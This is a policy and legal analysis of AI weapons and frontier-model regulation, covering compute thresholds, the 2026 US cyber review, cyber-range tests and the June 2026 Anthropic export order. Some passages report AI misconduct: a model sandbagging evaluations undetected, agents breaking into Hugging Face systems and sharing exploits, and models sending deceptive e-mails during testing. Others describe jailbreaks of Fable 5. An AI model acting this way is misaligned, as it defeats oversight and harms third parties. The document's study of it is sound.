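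Earlier drafts required a tighter link between the parts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) referred to a "functionally integrated" combination. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari explains that this phrase excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a weather station whose data a missile battery can do without. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network the sensor that finds a target and the program that confirms it can change from one attack to the next. Assets that are not weapons might then count as components of a weapon and need an Article 36 review.

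That would make part of the dispute about decision-support systems moot. A program that proposes targets to an officer is outside paragraph 25 as long as the officer has to approve each one. The same program becomes part of an autonomous weapon if the army connects it directly to a launcher. If approval is only a setting that an operator can turn off, the word "capable" suggests that the program and launcher together count as an autonomous weapon even while the setting is on, although governments could well resist that reading.

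Under the elements, complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and systems that cannot comply are restricted. The elements omit the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and its proposed rule confining other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. That rule responds to the risk that a requisitioned bus may stop being a military objective between a weapon's launch and its arrival, which would not happen with a warship. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the principle of distinction, the duty to tell military from civilian targets, limits how armies use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing ones. The ICRC's request is consistent with that argument, since the ICRC describes its proposals as additions to existing law.

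Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that objections from Russia, the United States and others also led to the removal of references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those parts of the text would have applied earliest, well before a weapon reached the battlefield. The convention can apply that early, since its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids members to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. However, that ban covers a device with a recognisable design, which paragraph 25 deliberately does not require.

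On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members put off deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, but the conference works by consensus. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate treaty ban. The Swiss presidency called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear treaty mandate. Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that joined it, and the reluctant states include countries that already have the technology, as AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots'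 pact* (2026) points out.

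## Thresholds for AI models: training compute and tested capability

The description of autonomous weapons that governments agreed in Geneva applies to a weapon combined with other technology, so it excludes a general AI model not connected to a weapon. Lawmakers who wanted to regulate such models first used a parameter test based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Since June 2026 the US government has also had a capability test, which measures how well a model can attack computer systems.

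### Estimating training compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, a model predicts the next token, and a program then adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, to improve the prediction. For each parameter, the prediction takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition), and working out the adjustment takes about four more. This gives a widely used estimate:

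C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same amount of text takes 3.6 × 10²⁵. Meta released two Llama models of roughly these sizes in 2024. To reach 10²⁶ with that much text, a developer would need a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters.

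Some models use only part of their network for each token, so N should count only the parameters in that part, not the model's full advertised size. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model.

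An auditor can check the total number of operations against the hardware. If 16,000 chips each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they need about 65 days to complete 3.6 × 10²⁵. A developer would find it hard to hide that many chips, their electricity bill or the two months they spent running.

### What the figures set off

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What the developer must do | Status |
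|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training, security measures and safety-test results to the government | Rescinded on 20 January 2025 |
| US Diffusion Rule, entry 4E091, January 2025 | 10²⁶, closed weights only | Get a licence to export the weights | Not enforced |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | In force |
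| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In both states, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has duties under EU law, but the model falls below all the general American thresholds, including those no longer in use.

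Only the Diffusion Rule was an export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the dual-use list for the weights of advanced closed models, and required a licence to send them to anyone in any country, including allies. The bureau chose to control weights because a model's basic design is often public or easy to work out, while training new weights is much harder. It was worried about theft as well as sales, so whether it approved a transfer would depend partly on the recipient's security.

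The rule left out models whose weights anyone could download. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if their training had used more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau thus compared closed models with what was already available, much as Wassenaar members do before they list an item.

Exporters never had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before their obligations were due to begin, that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. A rule stays in the regulations until another published rule removes it, so some accounts call this one rescinded and others call it unenforced. The difference would matter mainly to a later government that wanted to revive the rule.

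The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can then argue that the model is a harmless exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results and number of business users. The Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it is of little use as a weapons control.

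### The case for counting, and small military models

A developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens before training begins, so it can tell months in advance whether a model will pass a compute threshold. It can test the model's capabilities only once the model exists. Compute also depends on specialised chips, which are made by a few manufacturers and which export officials already know how to license.

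A model's training compute also has some connection with how dangerous it is. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces this idea to research showing that language models improve fairly predictably with more parameters, data and computing power. Later work suggested that some abilities appear abruptly in large models, which gave governments a reason to look for a threshold that developers should not cross unnoticed.

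Gupta and Reddie think governments then treated a practical bottleneck for frontier research as a measure of weapons risk. One of their counterexamples is the Ukrainian army, which runs models with millions of parameters on small computers roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip. Another is Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin data set for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

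By a rough estimate, such models fall far below the training-compute thresholds. Suppose an image detector needs 10 billion operations to process a picture and three times as many to learn from it. Training it on 100,000 pictures, with 300 passes through the set, would take about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about a hundred-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

These examples are a strong argument against using compute as the only boundary for military AI, but a weaker one against using it for general models. A design test can cover even a small model built to detect destroyers. The 2023 order also partly addressed the problem by setting a compute threshold a thousand times lower for biological models.

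Efficiency is a more serious difficulty, because better training methods produce more ability from the same number of operations each year. Gupta and Reddie point to two strong Chinese models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, that developers trained on chips American export rules allowed. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 takes 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 56-bit limit on encryption became outdated in a similar way, though because of faster hardware.

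The simple estimate also misses work developers do after the main training run, such as having a model practise on programming problems and learn from its successes, or learn from a stronger model's answers. California's law counts the developer's own fine-tuning and similar work towards the total. But no training figure includes the computing power customers use later, even though a team of agents that spends a week trying to break into a computer system may succeed where one short attempt fails.

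Gupta and Reddie also object on political grounds, arguing that the United States never specified which harm its compute thresholds were meant to prevent, so industry could easily turn the debate to competitiveness. Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule, citing the burden on companies and the damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the government also approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

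Defining the harm more carefully would probably help, but the history of drones suggests it would not be enough. The missile regime's founders knew exactly which harm they wanted to prevent, and the United States still reinterpreted the rules when it wanted to sell more drones.

Compute therefore seems most useful as a first filter. Officials can use it to identify which general models are worth an expensive test before release, provided they lower the threshold as methods improve and can add models that fall below it.

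### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not set a compute figure.

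A participating developer can first ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early release is meant to let banks and waterworks use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before intruders can use it to find them.

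All of this is voluntary. The order specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing a model. "Covered" status therefore differs greatly from being "controlled" on an export list. It leads to a request for access, which the developer can refuse without breaking the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the new category to the dual-use items on the Wassenaar list, such as lasers and sensors. It notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials draw the criteria too narrowly. The order's wording would also exclude a model that was very good at designing poisons but poor at hacking, because the benchmark measures only cyber skill.

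Lawyers doubted from the start that companies would feel free to decline to participate. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the framework "voluntary in form". *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warned that companies that stay out might be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to other companies' models.

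On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models through a letter issued under its export powers. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House then asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The framework did not yet exist at the time. These events gave developers another reason to cooperate, because a company that has watched officials restrict a competitor's models can reasonably suspect that refusing a voluntary review would have consequences.

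### The August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework had met its deadline, but would not discuss its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went through it with leading AI companies the next day. Only companies taking part would see the details, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system.

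Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed participants. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. According to one of Nolan's sources, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and reviewers from several agencies assess it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the company's own staff have limited access to it.

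Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This may help companies that publish their weights, because they avoid a possible 30-day delay, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The omission is awkward for security, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights after officials find a problem. The framework could do little about Chinese models anyway, since their developers have little reason to volunteer them to the NSA.

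The best-known review so far was of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The day before the model's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The government has not published its findings or said whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. In late August an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

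There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests that publishing detailed attack tests could help malicious users evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer that had the questions could also train a model to score well or badly on them. Neither reason explains why the rules on access, timing and eligibility are also secret.

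Secrecy also makes errors hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, and that the national standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. Those centres could catch technical mistakes without revealing the tests, but a developer disputing a result would still be unable to see the evidence behind it.

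This would become a bigger problem if the government made the system compulsory. The Ninth Circuit objected to encryption licensing partly because officials applied no specific standard and applicants could not go to court. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. At present, a developer that distrusts the benchmark has some protection because it can decline to take part.

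### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Several AI companies had their own capability thresholds before the government did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two levels for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI defines the higher level, "Critical", by either of two abilities:

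- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- The model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when its user gives it only a general goal.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI said the model's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. OpenAI still released the model broadly the same day, but reaching that level had led it to add safeguards. It had isolated its development systems more strictly, encrypted saved versions of the model, monitored the model's work and trained it to resist jailbreaks better.

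Other companies set different thresholds. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework included a cyber threshold for models that could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. In May 2025 Anthropic had formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but for cyber operations it had promised only to keep investigating. That month it applied stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold.

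Treating doubt as a reason for caution is sensible because companies then have no incentive to leave a test unfinished. But each company writes its own definition, chooses or commissions the tests, and decides how to act on the results. Someone comparing a "Critical" model from one company with an unlabelled model from another therefore learns very little about which is more dangerous. A shared test would help, and the best public example comes from Britain.

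### Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an institute range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on harder ranges.

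The hardest range is Zero Energy. Designers of such ranges often plant a weakness for the attacker to find, so they know there is a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that this network had stronger security controls and no planted route in. Each model had to find its own way in without human help, and with its cyber safeguards switched off.

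| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

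This is the best public evidence that testers can measure a dangerous capability directly. The models had to complete a whole attack, which is much closer to real harm than answering questions about hacking. The older model's failures show that the range was not trivially easy, and the repeated runs make luck an unlikely explanation. With a true success rate of 78 per cent on this network, GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in 20.

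That calculation applies only to this network, and a company with different software might be harder or easier to break into. Zero Energy also had no security team to notice the intrusion, whereas a real intruder has to avoid detection. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended, and more than a real intruder usually has. The result shows that these models can attack a hardened network by themselves, but not how often they would succeed against a defended one.

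A second evaluator, Irregular, found a large improvement but a lower limit to Astra's abilities than the first had. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real systems. Astra solved 86 (38 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 per cent), but Astra solved none of the challenges on fully hardened targets. Both evaluations support treating Astra as a major advance, but they leave some doubt about what "hardened" means, and OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on that word. A law based on that definition would have to specify which defences a target must have to count as hardened.

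### What can change a result

A model's score depends partly on the tools around it. The consulting company Booz Allen scored models on attacks against a network, judging success by network records rather than the models' own accounts. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos scored 80, Grok-4.5 scored 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46. Only Mythos broke in without a stolen password. Adding inexpensive software then erased the ranking.

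A legal threshold of, say, 60 on that test would have covered one model and missed others that were just as dangerous with the right software. Testers can reduce this error by giving each model the best available tools and a generous budget. But they cannot anticipate a tool that somebody writes the following month, so the law needs to set an expiry date for each result or require retesting.

Safeguards can change the outcome in the other direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can restrict an account after the first few. Even so,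 a high refusal rate does not by itself make a model safe against an attacker who keeps trying.

Evaluators can fairly report a hosted model's scores both with and without safeguards. The score without safeguards measures the capability available to someone who steals the weights, and the score with safeguards measures what an ordinary customer can get.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a capability test. Astra was able to underperform in evaluations and avoid detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI has not reported that the model does this without being told to, and found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. But a law that rewarded low scores would give a dishonest developer a reason to train a model to get them. A capability test depends on the model trying to do well, whereas export officials can measure a drone's cargo bay directly.

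Testing at the wrong time can miss a danger too. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy and the next major model always succeeded, so past scores would not have given much warning. And by the time a model is tested shortly before launch, the developer's staff may have used it for months. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an unreleased model was partly responsible. OpenAI traced the episode to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another and sharing partial exploits.

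Realistic testing of AI models can endanger other people, which measuring a knife rarely does. Nolan reports that during a British evaluation in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive e-mails. The testers had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. Evaluators of hacking agents therefore have to build a secure laboratory before they start testing.

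### Absolute danger or added danger

Even if a model gets a perfect score on a capability test, officials still have to decide whether the legal test is how dangerous the model is in absolute terms or how much danger it adds to what people can already get.

In an invented example, moderately skilled intruders break into a test network 10 per cent of the time without AI, 60 per cent with the best freely downloadable model, and 65 per cent with a new hosted model. The hosted model is very dangerous on an absolute test, but a test of added danger counts only the five percentage points it adds over the free model. Stopping its export would mostly send customers to the free model.

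The argument from added danger appeared in the dispute over encryption, and it is why the Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Meta's February 2025 framework used a particularly demanding version, under which a model was rated at the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome.

This approach is weak because the baseline keeps rising. If each new model is compared with the last one, ten releases that each add five points can raise intruders' success rate from 10 to 60 per cent without any of them passing a ten-point limit. OpenAI's April 2025 threshold for biological and chemical weapons avoided this by comparing models with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline prevents the drift, but over time it becomes in effect an absolute test and covers models that everybody already has.

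The hacking ability available through open-weight models is rising quickly. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the AI Security Institute's finding that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skill, down from six to ten. Open models also cost much less to run, and users can easily get around their safeguards. If the lag stays the same, an open model will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027.

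Whether to measure absolute or added danger depends on the decision. A hospital planning its defences should consider absolute danger, because it doesn't matter to the hospital which model an intruder uses. An official deciding whether to restrict one model should consider added danger, because a restriction helps only while nobody can get the same ability elsewhere. For Astra, that period may be a few months, which could be long enough for trusted partners to repair the worst flaws. If the restriction continued after an equally capable open model appeared, it would mainly burden Astra's legitimate users.

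## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

From 12 to 30 June 2026, the US government used export law to restrict two Anthropic AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the restrictions by sending Anthropic an is-informed letter, which took effect immediately. No compute threshold, published capability test or control-list entry covered the models.

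### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Their finding reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

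Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, so the requirement also applied to some of Anthropic's own employees in the United States.

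Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone that night, including American customers, to whom the licence requirement did not apply. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the export order, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. One likely reason is that officials could approve Mythos 5's few users by name, but not the users of Fable 5, which was on general sale.

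On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests for coding help more often than before. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

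### A cyber weapon or a few known flaws

The government published no account of the danger, so its side comes mainly from people close to it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks describing what the jailbreak enabled as the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

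Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, described a narrow jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. The company later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify them too. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried, at least eight in total, could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

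These accounts differ partly because Anthropic measured how much danger the jailbreak added beyond what people could already get, while Sacks was describing how dangerous a jailbroken Fable might be. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable runs on the same underlying model, so a jailbreak that defeated all its safeguards would be serious.

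Nobody has published evidence that this jailbreak did so. The public record better supports Anthropic's account, but that record consists mostly of the company's own tests, which covered only the flaws in one report. Those tests can't show what else the technique might have unlocked with more effort.

Reactions were just as divided. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. He argued that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you. Others suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year in a dispute over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, a former official in the same administration, pointed out that it wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China while keeping the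 best American models from Britain.

### What the item was

American export rules apply to commodities, software and technology. Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not specify which category a model falls under, or whether "model" meant the weights, the running system or its answers.

As Rozenshtein argues, the weights fit export law best because they are a file that somebody can copy and send. The Diffusion Rule had treated them as technology. But a control on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

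The law firm Mayer Brown read the letter as covering the models themselves. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that this would be the first time the Commerce Department had treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. But "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter does not identify any such item. A running model is also an odd kind of information, since a customer who asks Fable to repair a program gets a repaired program and learns very little about how Fable works.

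A model's answer may also be controlled technology if, for example, it explains how to build a controlled radar component, just as it might be if a person had written it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test of whether current models give such answers. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, ran the test with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department which items fall under the military export rules, ITAR. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of the US Munitions List. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled technical data under ITAR.

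The institute did not build anything from the answers, so some may have been wrong. Outsiders can't check its classifications because it withheld the categories to avoid giving anyone a guide. The test is good evidence that models can produce such information, but it isn't good evidence of how often they do so or how useful the information is.

Both sets of American rules exempt information that is already public, and much of what a model writes comes from public sources. Just Security argues that the exemption may not apply when a model combines scattered facts into something nobody has published. A reply to one user also does not count as publication. On this view, the provider is the exporter, and it can face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model.

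A provider could hardly comply with such a rule. Classifying one technical document can take an expert hours, and whether sharing it requires a licence depends on who receives it. The same model reply might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. The model would have to make these decisions for every reply, using whatever its user chose to reveal about nationality and location.

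Treating answers as the item would have solved one problem for the government, because answers reach foreign users even though weights do not. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick's letter controlled the models and did not mention any class of answer. Amazon's findings would also have made a weak test case, because BIS's guidance on hacking tools leaves exploits outside the cyber entries and the rules exempt technology exchanged to get a flaw repaired.

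### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The regulations define an export in two main ways: sending or taking an item out of the United States, and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. Neither definition fits a hosted model very well, because the user receives only the model's answers.

BIS had long held that this kind of service is not an export. It said so in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies came to rely on that advice. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could host commercial or dual-use software on an American server and let foreigners use it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that a release has to reveal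 the technology, so potential access is not enough.

The table applies that earlier practice and the June letter to four invented cases.

| What happens | What the foreign person gets | An export under earlier practice? | Licence needed under the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies Fable's weights to a customer's data centre in Ireland | The whole model | Yes | Yes |
| An Indian engineer on a work visa handles the weights in San Francisco | Probably technology | Probably, as a deemed export | Yes |
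| A Canadian student in Ohio asks Fable to fix a homework program | An answer | No, unless the answer is controlled technology | Yes |
| A bank in Singapore uses Fable over the internet | Answers | No, unless an answer is controlled technology | Yes |

Most of Fable's foreign users were in the same position as the student or the bank. To defend the letter, the government would have to show that access to a model counts as release of the model.

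One possible argument relies on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. A rival that distils Fable comes close to copying some of its skills but does not obtain its weights.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers this with the older example of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but that possibility does not make object code a controlled release. The same reasoning should apply to Fable's answers, because reconstructing the model from them is harder still. Even if the distillation argument works for a customer who sends millions of systematic questions, it does not justify cutting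 off the student in Ohio.

The argument from the law's purpose is stronger. Governments control exports to keep certain abilities away from certain people. A hosted model gives users abroad, in Reddie's words, "access to capability rather than possession of technology", but a foreign intelligence service looking for flaws in a power company's software may not care which it gets. If the law covers only possession, it misses much of the danger. That is a good reason to change the law, but it does not show that the existing law already covers access.

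The Remote Access Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025 by Representative Michael Lawler, would make that change by letting BIS regulate remote access to items under its rules. The House passed it in January 2026. It was still not law in mid-November, and senators were weighing several other bills on China's access to American chips and AI, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

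Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority before it can control remote access. Courts tend to give little weight to bills that Congress has not passed, so the bill is only modest evidence. BIS would have more trouble explaining away 17 years of its own advice. If the bill passed, it would settle whether BIS can control remote use, but BIS would still have to decide which models and users to control.

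### A military-intelligence rule applied to everyone

Commentators had to guess at the order's legal basis until the letter was public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, written before then, predicted that the order would rest on rules about weapons of mass destruction, but the text that Bloomberg published on 16 June cited a different basis.

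The order's first legal ground was section 744.22 of the export regulations. This section lets BIS require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence uses, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Because the section is a catch-all, the government did not need to show that Fable was "specially designed" for anything.

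Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the letter covered every foreign person worldwide, including civilians in allied countries, and the firm found no precedent for imposing such a broad requirement on this ground.

The best defence of that breadth is that users can lie about who and where they are, but that is a poor reason to restrict access by nationality. Officials could argue that they had to restrict all foreign accounts to stop the few dangerous ones, since an account in Toronto may belong to somebody working for the Russian government. But such a person may also have an account in Chicago, and the letter left Americans free to use both Fable and the other model.

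The second ground was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 statute behind the regulations. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, including controls imposed by informing a person that a licence is required. Lutnick's letter fits that description well, but the section is meant for technology that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and public notice.

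On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had gone through that process. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. The second of these questions was the most practical for other developers, who had no published standard for checking their own models.

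Rozenshtein called the legal authority for the order plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay called it "novel and uncertain", but they disagree less than those words suggest. Rozenshtein, writing on 15 June before the letter was public, meant that BIS regulates technology and can act by letter. He already doubted that remote use of a model is an export, and thought a ban on all foreign access would depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Now that the letter's full text is available, the authority looks fairly strong for controlling the weights and weak for restricting ordinary use of Fable.

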